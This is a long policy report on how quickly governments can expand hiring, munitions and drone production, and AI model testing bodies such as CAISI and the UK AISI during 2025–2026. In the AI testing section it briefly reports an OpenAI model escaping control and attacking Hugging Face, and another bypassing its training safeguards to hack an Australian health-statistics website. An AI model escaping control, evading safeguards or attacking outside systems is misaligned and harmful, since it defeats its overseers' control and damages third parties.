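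In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a programme to bring mostly early-career technologists into government for two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March. OPM tested and screened applicants centrally, then gave agencies shared lists to choose from. According to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, the lists held more than 700 people by mid-April, but the head of OPM, Scott Kupor, wasn't sure whether anyone had started work.

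A month later the programme had made 180 to 200 hires, ten of whom had started, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that it had about 500 engineers by 18 November and that Kupor said it was going really well. The programme had planned to hire all 1,000 in three and a half months but took eleven to reach half that number, which is about a sixth of the planned pace. Those 500 would replace about 3 per cent of the IT staff who had left.

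The delay came mostly from the hiring agencies rather than a shortage of willing applicants. OPM had hundreds of screened candidates when no more than a handful had started work. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials were confused about which rules applied and weren't used to hiring from a central list. The housing department said it would gladly take 50 to 100 of the recruits, but it had only just reached background checks in May because it first had to overhaul its own hiring process.

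A second attempt should go faster, because agencies now know the rules and OPM has its tests and lists ready. But Tech Force recruits are mostly young software engineers and data scientists, and many will work on modernising old systems. The programme is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can hire capable beginners than of how quickly it can hire people who already know how to test an advanced AI model.

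### Faster routes and what they cost

When American agencies face a severe shortage of candidates, they can use direct-hire authority, which lets them hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. A manager can offer the job to any qualified person as soon as one applies, but gives up the comparison that might have found a better one, along with some protection against favouritism. Direct hire doesn't shorten vetting. CAISI used it to advertise for technical staff to evaluate AI systems. Many managers don't use hiring flexibilities like this one because they don't know about them. In a fiscal 2024 survey that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 26 per cent were unaware of them.

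The terms in the CAISI notice may also be hard to accept for someone leaving a well-paid permanent job. The appointment may begin with a one-year trial, and it ends after that year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. It can be extended for up to four years without a new competition.

Higher pay can help governments recruit, though it rarely matches what AI companies offer. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW, while the older US Digital Corps started its fellows in Washington on $86,000. Tech Force's salaries put recent graduates on one of the top ordinary pay grades, where they may earn more than the experienced colleagues who have to teach them. A person familiar with the programme thought it was unclear how this would affect morale.

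Some officials would rather hire experts for a few years than compete to keep them for their whole careers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Short terms widen the pool of candidates, but a specialist who takes six months to train and leaves after two years does only 18 months of full work. They also leave at about the time they would be most useful for training others.

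A secondment, in which a company lends an employee to the government, brings in experience quickly but can compromise independence. Tech Force borrows managers from its partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. The managers take unpaid leave and may keep company shares that they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved this arrangement, but it worries ethics specialists. The shares matter less if a manager is repairing a housing database. An official who tested AI models while holding OpenAI shares would have a financial interest in the results, whether the models were OpenAI's or a competitor's. The agency could keep that person away from such tests, but those may be where it most needs help.

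Contractors let a government hire a whole team at once and stop paying when the work is done. But the government still needs enough experts of its own to specify the work and judge the results, or the contractor ends up checking its own work. The FBI failed to keep enough of these experts for its case-management software. The government also loses much of what the team learned when the contract ends. New contractor staff may wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance, so contracting saves the most time when the firm already employs cleared people.

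### How experienced staff limit growth

Even with money, candidates and clearances, an organisation can grow only as fast as its experienced staff can train newcomers. Take an invented AI testing body with 30 experienced people, each of whom can train one newcomer every six months. In the best case, every newcomer then becomes a trainer immediately, so the staff doubles every six months:

30 × 2³ = 240 people after 18 months.

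This is an illustration, not a forecast, and small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. The table shows what happens if a tenth of the staff leave at the end of each six-month period, if newcomers need another six months of practice before they can train anyone, and if both are true.

| Trained staff | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
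| A tenth leave every six months | 30 | 54 | 97 | 175 |
| Newcomers need six more months before training others | 30 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Both | 30 | 54 | 73 | 109 |

With both changes, the body ends up at less than half its best-case size. The table also assumes that the first group of newcomers arrives on day one. At the average American time to hire, they would arrive more than three months later, and those who needed a full clearance for their training would start even later.

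Training takes time away from other work too. If each trainer spends half the week teaching, the original 30 do the work of only 15 for the first six months, when the government most wants results. The director could keep half of them on urgent tests and have the other half train, but then only 15 newcomers would be ready by month 6.

Classes can ease this limit, since one instructor can teach 20 people to use standard testing software, much as TSA taught its screeners. It is harder to teach a class to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks an ability or because the test was badly designed. People probably learn that mostly by working on real tests with someone who has made the mistakes before. American aircraft makers had the same problem with managers during the Second World War.

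Early departures do the most damage. If ten of the original 30 leave before the expansion starts, the best case after 18 months falls from 240 people to 160. Keeping those ten, even at salaries that seem extravagant, would probably be cheaper than recruiting and training 80 people to make up the shortfall.

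## Planning when deliveries are years away

Missiles, like experienced staff, can take longer to replace than a crisis lasts. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in the spring of 2026, lasted 39 days. The expected wait for a first Tomahawk cruise missile is 34 months, about 26 times as long. On that schedule, the first missile from the $22.9 billion contract that CSIS dates to August 2026 will arrive around June 2029.

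Missiles ordered this way arrive too late to help in the crisis that prompted the order. They add to stocks for the next crisis, which may call for a different weapon. Until they arrive, the armed forces have to manage with what they have, and the next crisis may come first. In July an American official told The Washington Post that the United States was planning for a wider war with Iran and lacked the munitions to sustain it safely.

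### How long the wait is

The Tomahawk's delivery time is not unusual, since CSIS gives a range of 25 to 51 months for advanced American missiles. Rebuilding a stockpile takes longer than getting a first delivery, and the extra time depends on the size of the stockpile the country wants.

Ruhe and Cicurel (2026), in *Arsenal of Procrastination*, estimate 3.5 to 6 years for four important missiles. They work for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), an advocacy institute that favours a stronger American military and close defence ties with Israel. They argue for much larger orders, so their assumptions matter. They assume that a war with China would last as long as Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and use twice as many missiles. They then add the amount used in Epic Fury for a smaller war elsewhere, and half that amount as a reserve to deter a third opponent.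 The required stock is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 times what the United States used in Epic Fury.

| Missile | Used against Iran | Left | Required | Shortfall | Years to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 interceptor | 1,200 | 1,100 | 4,200 | 3,100 | about 4 |
| THAAD interceptor | 200 | 184 | 700 | 516 | about 4 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 850 | 2,250 | 2,975 | 725 | about 3.5 |
| JASSM-ER air-launched cruise missile | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,850 | 2,350 | about 6 |

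The last column assumes that production of the first three missiles rises as their manufacturers have promised. The JASSM-ER has no such agreement.

Ruhe and Cicurel call the doubling for China a "back-of-the-envelope" assumption, and the shortfall depends heavily on it. The shortfall would be 1,900 if a war with China used as many PAC-3s as the war with Iran did, and 5,500 if it used four times as many. The paper's estimates of how many years production would take also look unreliable. It gives the Tomahawk about 3 years at today's normal production rate but about 3.5 years at a promised rate four times as high, which makes sense only if the second figure includes a delay that the first leaves out.

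The estimates at today's rates also assume that the United States gets everything each production line makes, but much of it goes to other countries. Of the $4.76 billion in the April 2026 PAC-3 contract, $4.5 billion was for production already owed to foreign customers. Even with a target far lower than JINSA's, the wait would be long. Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that replacing only what was used in the war would take two to four years at normal production rates.

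### The gap in the meantime

Take the planned rise in PAC-3 MSE capacity from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. If capacity rises evenly over four years and the factories use all of it, they will make

(600 + 2,000) / 2 × 4 = 5,200 interceptors.

Production at the full rate from the start would have yielded 8,000 interceptors over the four years, 2,800 more than the gradual increase yields. That shortfall is more than twice the number of interceptors the United States used against Iran. During those four years, the government has to cover it from stock, find a substitute or do without.

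Assuming steady growth is optimistic, because new factories tend to add no output for a long time and then a lot. If output stayed at 600 a year for two years and then rose steadily to 2,000 a year over the next two, the total would be 3,800 and the gap would be 4,200.

By the same arithmetic, if the four-year expansion had begun a year sooner, the factories would already be making 950 interceptors a year on day one, and would make 6,425 over the next four years instead of 5,200. The extra 1,225 are about as many as the United States used in the whole campaign.

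### Making the existing stock last

Rationing interceptors works immediately and needs no new factory. Ruhe and Cicurel would save PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors for ballistic missiles and other threats that cheaper weapons can't stop. Commanders could also fire fewer interceptors at each target. Iran fired about 7,780 missiles and drones during the campaign, and launching the usual two interceptors at each would have required about 15,560 from the United States, Israel and the Gulf states combined.

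Firing one interceptor at each incoming missile instead of two halves the number used but lets more missiles through. Suppose, for illustration, that each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the others. Against 100 missiles, firing two at each uses 200 interceptors and stops 96 missiles on average, while firing one at each uses 100 and stops 80. The second hundred interceptors stop only 16 more missiles, which is worthwhile if the missiles are heading for a city but not if they are heading for empty desert. Rationing therefore works best when commanders can tell in time where the missiles are heading.

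The Pentagon also rationed missiles by location. It moved most of its JASSM-ERs to where they could be used against Iran, leaving about 425 outside the Middle East. In a 2024 simulation of a war with China, American forces fired 500 JASSM-ERs in three weeks.

Allies can help sooner than a factory can, because they may already hold missiles. But they often want the same missile for the same reason, and the United States has taken its allies' places in the queue. Japan had ordered 400 Tomahawks for delivery by April 2028 and may now wait up to two years longer, and the Pentagon has warned Lithuania and other buyers around the Baltic that deliveries may be late. This does Washington little harm at first, but it may do more later, since foreign orders help keep American production lines running between American orders, and a customer that has lost its place once has a reason to buy elsewhere.

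Allies can also make missiles themselves. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries already builds PAC-3s in Japan under licence, and that production line can help now. In July 2026 President Trump announced that Ukraine would get a licence to make Patriot interceptors, but a Ukrainian line would first need equipment, workers and qualified suppliers, so it belongs with the other preparations for a later crisis.

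### Paying before the crisis

A government that starts a year early must order missiles before anyone knows whether they will be needed, and it may order the wrong ones. A missile's electronics age much faster than its motor and casing. In many designs, the manufacturer has built the seeker, processor and datalink into the body to save money, so changing one of them means testing the whole missile again.

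A buyer can reduce this risk by committing early to parts that are slow to make and unlikely to change, and waiting to commit to the rest. Ruhe and Cicurel want several missiles to share motors, seekers and guidance sections, so that a part ordered for one could go into another. The Army is trying something similar with a planned low-cost interceptor. According to CSIS, the Army is splitting the design into segments and acquiring their intellectual property, partly to avoid depending on one bottlenecked producer.

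Loidolt also suggests that officials agree in advance on which statements or actions by an adversary would trigger faster production. That could save more time than any change to a factory. The Pentagon lost about two years deciding whether it needed mine-resistant trucks, and an agreed trigger would at least have made officials start that debate earlier.

A government can also pay for the ability to produce something instead of for the product. It can place small regular orders to keep a production line running, pay a manufacturer to hold machines and trained workers in reserve, or pay for the tests that qualify a second supplier. Using existing capacity may be the cheapest option. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon bought 341 PAC-3s from a line that can make 650 a year with one ordinary shift. It bought 37 THAAD interceptors from a line that can make 48, and about 60 Tomahawks from one that can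 make 250. Foreign customers used some of the spare PAC-3 capacity, but the Tomahawk line was clearly underused a few months before the Navy used 850 of the missiles.

Payments for warm capacity are a kind of insurance, as Loidolt says, so they can be judged like insurance. Suppose that keeping a line warm costs $40 million a year and that each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in which the country needs it. The payments break even if having the line ready would be worth

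40 / 0.05 = $800 million

when the crisis comes. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for the real ones. The sum is still useful because it makes people on each side state what they believe. An official who refuses to pay must think that the crisis is less likely than 5 per cent a year, or that getting the missiles years earlier would be worth less than $800 million.

### Buying something simpler

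The remaining choice is to buy a weapon that is easier to make, even if it does less. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for cheaper cruise missiles with Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5. The four companies are to supply more than 10,000 missiles, launched from shipping containers, by the beginning of 2030. The Air Force plans to request more than 27,000 air-launched missiles over five years under a parallel programme.

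Anduril's share is at least 1,000 Barracuda-500M missiles a year for three years. The company says workers can assemble one in 30 hours with ten common hand tools, according to Military Times' *US Army to receive thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in Anduril deal* (2026). The missile carries a 100-pound payload, about a tenth the weight of a Tomahawk's warhead, so it can replace a Tomahawk against a radar or a fuel truck but probably not against a bunker. These are all planned figures. Low-cost missiles also lack the multiyear purchasing authority that Congress has granted for some expensive ones, so their makers have the same reason to hesitate before building a large factory.

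A better test is whether a product has reached the troops. The Drone Dominance Program buys small first-person-view (FPV) drones that explode on their target. The pilot steers through a headset showing video from the drone's camera. The Department of War published its request for offers on 17 December 2025 and began the first competition, called a Gauntlet, two months later. In March the programme's director told senators that units would receive 30,000 drones within five months for about $150 million (DefenseScoop, 2026).

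| Date | Number of drones | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | over 200,000 | planned purchases by 2027 |
| March 2026 | 30,000 | planned first orders |
| June 2026 | 20,000 | actual orders |
| June 2026 | 2,960 | shipped |
| June 2026 | 1,040 | accepted |
| 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | actual orders |
| 25 August 2026 | 13,440 | delivered, some of them still awaiting inspection |
| September 2026 | about 60,000 | planned second orders |

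The June figures are Breaking Defense's (2026) reading of the programme's public tracker. That month, a Department of War statement quoted a senior official saying "We have ordered 30,000". CSIS gives a target of 340,000 drones by the end of 2027, well above the programme's published target.

The programme's winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By late August, after more than five months, they had delivered 60 per cent of what the Pentagon had ordered, and only three of the eleven companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips made outside China, since American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. Three companies, including one that had finished delivering,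 had no accepted drones because everything they had delivered was still waiting for inspection.

The first accepted drones arrived about six months after the request for offers, which is still very fast by the standards of missiles. But the companies were building on earlier work. The top-scoring drone, from the British company Skycutter, was a version of one the Ukrainian firm SkyFall already made. Skycutter puts SkyFall's output at 123,000 drones a month, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). If that is right, SkyFall makes about nine times as many drones in a month as the Pentagon's eleven suppliers together delivered in five months.

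Announcements about drones need the same care as announcements about shells. In November the Pentagon reported delivering more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East. Yeni Şafak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces* reports that about 1,300 were attack drones and over 24,000 were counter-drone systems.

### Ukraine's drones since 2022

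Ukraine has gone furthest in using a simple substitute for scarce munitions. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports the Ukrainian security council's view that FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery ammunition was short, and that they now cause about 60 per cent of Russian losses. Each drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. The United States budgeted about $5,000 a drone for its first orders.

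| Year | Drones made or delivered | Plans and capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 to 5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | capacity of up to 4 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million of all kinds; about 3 million FPV drones | – |
| 2026 | 3.7 times the deliveries of the same period in 2025, by October | 7 million of all kinds planned; capacity for over 8 million FPV drones |

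The ranges are wide because sources count different things, but growth was enormous by any of these counts. The lowest figures for 2022 and 2024 are from the research group StateWatch, which left out drones made for charities, city councils and individual military units (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025). For 2023, a Kyiv School of Economics study reported by United24 Media found 300,000 drones, the Georgetown Security Studies Review gives 600,000, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000.

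The most reliable figures are for deliveries. *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025) reports that the state procurement agency had supplied 2.4 million FPV drones that year by 24 December, and that another 200,000 had come through an online ordering system. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that contracts in 2026 were running at 5.5 times the previous year's level and deliveries at 3.7 times. Deliveries had therefore risen by 270 per cent, more slowly than orders.

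Ukraine's drone industry could grow quickly because small companies needed little equipment to enter it. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counted 41 new firms in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, with nearly all of the growth in drones. These firms could also buy cheap Chinese parts, which the Pentagon's suppliers can't do. According to a Snake Island Institute study, Ukraine moved from importing drones in 2022 to assembling them domestically by 2024, but still depended on imported components.

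Ukraine made at most a few thousand drones in the year of the invasion and did not pass a million a year until 2024. It needed about two years to reach that scale even though it was fighting for survival, drones are easy to make and parts were readily available. Drones have only partly replaced artillery, but they have done better at saving expensive interceptors. Just Security reports that by early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and that in February these brought down 70 per cent of the Shahed attack drones intercepted around Kyiv. Using them against Shaheds saves Patriot missiles, although they are no use against ballistic missiles.

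### The case against standing capacity

Idle capacity is expensive because it must be paid for every year, whether or not there is a crisis. The Army bought no Stingers for 18 years. If keeping the production line ready had cost $40 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would have been $720 million, more than the $624.6 million ceiling on the 2022 emergency order. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the government should have bought extra missiles with the money and stored them.

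For a missile that stores well, the sceptic may be right. The usual answer is that restarting a cold line takes years as well as money, and that a stockpile runs out without a working factory to refill it. Ruhe and Cicurel add that keeping skilled workers through slow periods costs far less than rebuilding the workforce in a war, though they give no figures for either. They do report that defence companies lost almost 15 per cent of their workers in 2024. At that rate, a line that stopped recruiting would lose half its people in a little over four years. A warm line therefore has to keep hiring and training, which costs more than just maintaining idle machinery. Loidolt would limit the expense by planning surges only for the most critical munitions, perhaps the fourteen that a Pentagon council has already identified.

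Obsolescence is a stronger objection for drones than for rocket motors. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of the drones flew 10 km. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Stockpiling 200,000 drones in March would have been a mistake. The programme instead buys in rounds about six months apart, each larger than the last, and lets companies that lose one round enter the next. It could also add a new type, a reusable bomber drone, partway through. One American company built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. A rocket-motor plant can't be redesigned every six months, but motors change much more slowly than drones, so the plant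 is less likely to be outdated when the crisis comes.

The hardest objection to answer is that suppliers may capture the arrangement. A company that the government pays to be ready gains whenever officials conclude that the country isn't ready enough, and it usually knows more than they do about what its factory can make. Ruhe and Cicurel want Congress to put munitions money in an account that the armed services can't draw on for ships and aircraft. That would give manufacturers the steady orders they need before they invest, but it would also make it harder to take money away from one that performs badly.

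The best protection is to pay for demonstrated output. The government could tie payments to what passes inspection in the production exercises Loidolt proposes. Drone Dominance already does some of this. Its public tracker lists each company's deliveries, and Neros, the first to complete its order, got another for 2,000 drones. The Pentagon can reward Neros because ten other companies want the work. It has much less leverage over the only qualified maker of a rocket motor, so it should probably spend a warm-capacity budget first on testing a second maker.

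## What governments did about AI testing after the shocks of 2026

The United States and Britain already had government teams testing advanced AI models when 2026 began, so both could expand existing teams instead of starting from nothing. Two shocks then tested how fast the teams could grow. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company released it only to selected organisations. In July its rival OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

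American officials reacted quickly and often. They gained access to more models and changed who was in charge several times, but by early December their testing centre had no more money than before April, and probably less. Britain responded more slowly but promised far more money.

### The testing bodies before April

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. A late-March presentation by NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure and out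 of adversaries' hands.

No law sets out these duties. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither AI companies nor other federal officials are legally obliged to listen to the centre. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, which have given it good access despite its lack of powers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do.

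Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before |
| $11 million | the base from which NIST planned the centre's 2027 budget |
| about $15 million | the 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $27 million or $28 million | the president's request for fiscal 2027 |
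| $55 million | Congress's total for all of NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026 |

The $10 million was a ceiling, since the spending deal described in MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* provided "up to" that amount. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the $15 million figure also includes about $5 million a year from a $10 million loan to the centre, which came from a federal fund for modernising technology and was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

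The two figures for the 2027 request probably differ because only one includes an inflation adjustment. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a $0.95 million inflation adjustment for AI and a further increase of $16.05 million. These add up to the $17 million increase that *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) attributes to CAISI.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a senior technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, a budget of $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, if the centre spent nothing on computing. The small team is strong by Washington's standards. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend.

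Britain's institute grew much faster. The government announced a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. When the taskforce's chair took over in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher specialising in advanced AI. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 during 2025. If that increase took 12 to 18 months, the technical staff doubled every 7 to 10 months. This is probably the fastest growth any government has achieved in this field, but the institute started with almost no technical staff, which made doubling easier.

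Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $89 million). That annual budget is almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or almost nine times if the comparison uses CAISI's $10 million appropriation.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU's AI Act. The office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy, so fewer could test a model. Its advantage is its legal authority over developers of general-purpose models, who have had duties under the act since August 2025. From August 2026, the act as passed in 2024 also lets the Commission demand information from these developers, test their models and fine them.

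| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | perhaps 30 to 40 | more than 100 technical staff | more than 125, many of them not testers |
| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | compulsory if needed, from August 2026 |
| Power to fine developers | no | no | yes, from August 2026 |

### The American response in spring

Only one of the main American responses in 2026 clearly helped the testing centre, by giving it access to models from more developers. None is known to have given it more money or technical staff.

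| Date in 2026 | Response | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Emergency task force and meetings | coordination between agencies |
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three developers | more access |
| 2 June | Executive order on testing | new authority, mainly for other agencies |
| June | Halt to CAISI's publications | less public output |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | use of authority that already existed |
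| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | voluntary promises |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | new leadership |
| October–November | CAISI officials told to report to the White House | new reporting lines |

The first reactions to Mythos were improvised. Within days, the White House set up a task force drawn from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from hackers, yet the Institute for Progress found that it still had no access to the model weeks after the release.

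In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

The agreements of 5 May were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and let experts from other agencies take part. They built on older partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to suit the new administration's priorities. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. This left outsiders with less information to check, though it doesn't show that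 the testing stopped.

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, about eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The order gave most of the work to other agencies. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Budd (2026) describes how the work was divided. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, were to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They would also decide which models are powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

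The executive order gave the work to an agency with far more hacking expertise than CAISI. But an executive order can't appropriate money, and CISA was a weak partner. CISA had been waiting for access to Mythos that spring, and by November senators were questioning the nominee for its director about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and the centre stopped publishing its evaluations. It had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May. The centre can still give its findings to officials, so the halt may not have reduced its most important work. But nobody outside government can now tell whether it is completing more or fewer evaluations than before. Businesses also lost a source of warnings about security flaws in models they might buy.

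The most forceful response was the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Officials imposed the export controls under existing law, which suggests that the power to stop a model was not what the government lacked most.

They seem to have had no settled way of using test results in the decision. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the tests made little difference. If so, they were a poor equivalent of accepted shells. Transformer describes officials and business leaders competing to influence the president, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then White House chief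 of staff, pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall held technical meetings with the company after the controls were in place.

### New chains of command in autumn

The Hugging Face disclosure came in July, the day before a House hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants a larger CAISI, said the attack showed how urgent its work was. Kratsios agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The centre lost another director that summer when Fall resigned after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily did both jobs.

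In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI met Trump and signed a one-page accord. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The layers include the companies' own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

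Trump called the promises "morally binding". They may lead companies to pay for more private auditing, but they give the government no new right to test a model or punish a company. As of 8 November 2026, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

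The Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. All four already had demanding jobs. One of them, Scott Kupor, also oversees the Tech Force hiring programme, so the group could help the centre recruit, but there is no public sign that it has.

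CAISI was also soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October CNA, a broadcaster, relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By early November, according to ABC News, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

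The new arrangement began to change almost at once. In November the administration announced that Cairncross, who had carried out the June executive order, was leaving. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that he lacked the credentials for the job. The chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, couldn't serve until the Senate confirmed her, so Clayton became acting national cyber director as well, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He now had three roles related to AI security.

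### Sidelined, or closer to decisions?

Transformer's main criticism is that the administration sidelined the government's best AI testers. It cites the export controls, the publication halt, and the documents that developers publish with new models. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is some evidence for the criticism, but CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form.

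Other critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, but wanted CAISI to work alongside the agency and publish its own results where possible, because outside researchers and companies build on them.

The administration argues that the centre was too far from the people making decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of the Mythos announcement. If so, the White House did not simply take control of the centre from another department. Some supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence,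 and perhaps more money. Secrecy also has a reasonable purpose when a test reveals how to break into real systems.

The June decisions give the administration's diagnosis some support. If CAISI's results reached officials and made little difference, the centre needed influence as well as staff, and people working near the president are more likely to gain that influence. But the remedy adds no testers, and three senior people are a large share of a team of perhaps 30 to 40. White House officials also leave quickly. Turnover hurt the FBI's software project, which had five chief information officers in a few years, and CAISI lost two directors between April and the end of the summer.

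A fair way to judge the move is by whether test results start to affect decisions and whether funding follows. Secrecy makes the effect on decisions hard for outsiders to judge, but funding is easier to track.

### American money that has not arrived

The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget to about $28 million. The Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos appeared, so the increase was not a response to the shock. The increase would pay for 34 new positions, which NIST counts as 25 full-time workers in the first year, presumably because recruits would start partway through the year.

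Congress had not provided the money by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the relevant spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. Any expansion of CAISSI would also come while NIST, its parent agency, was shrinking. The president's request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, and the House version would give them slightly less.

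Meanwhile, the government was on a stopgap budget, and the modernisation loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless the centre had some of the loan left, its available funding fell by a third on 1 October 2026, from about $15 million to $10 million. ABC News still put the figure at $10 million in November.

The administration could have found more money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of its main research account of about $1.1 billion. The gap between the centre's appropriation and the president's request is only $18 million, less than 3 per cent of the ceiling on the 2022 Stinger order.

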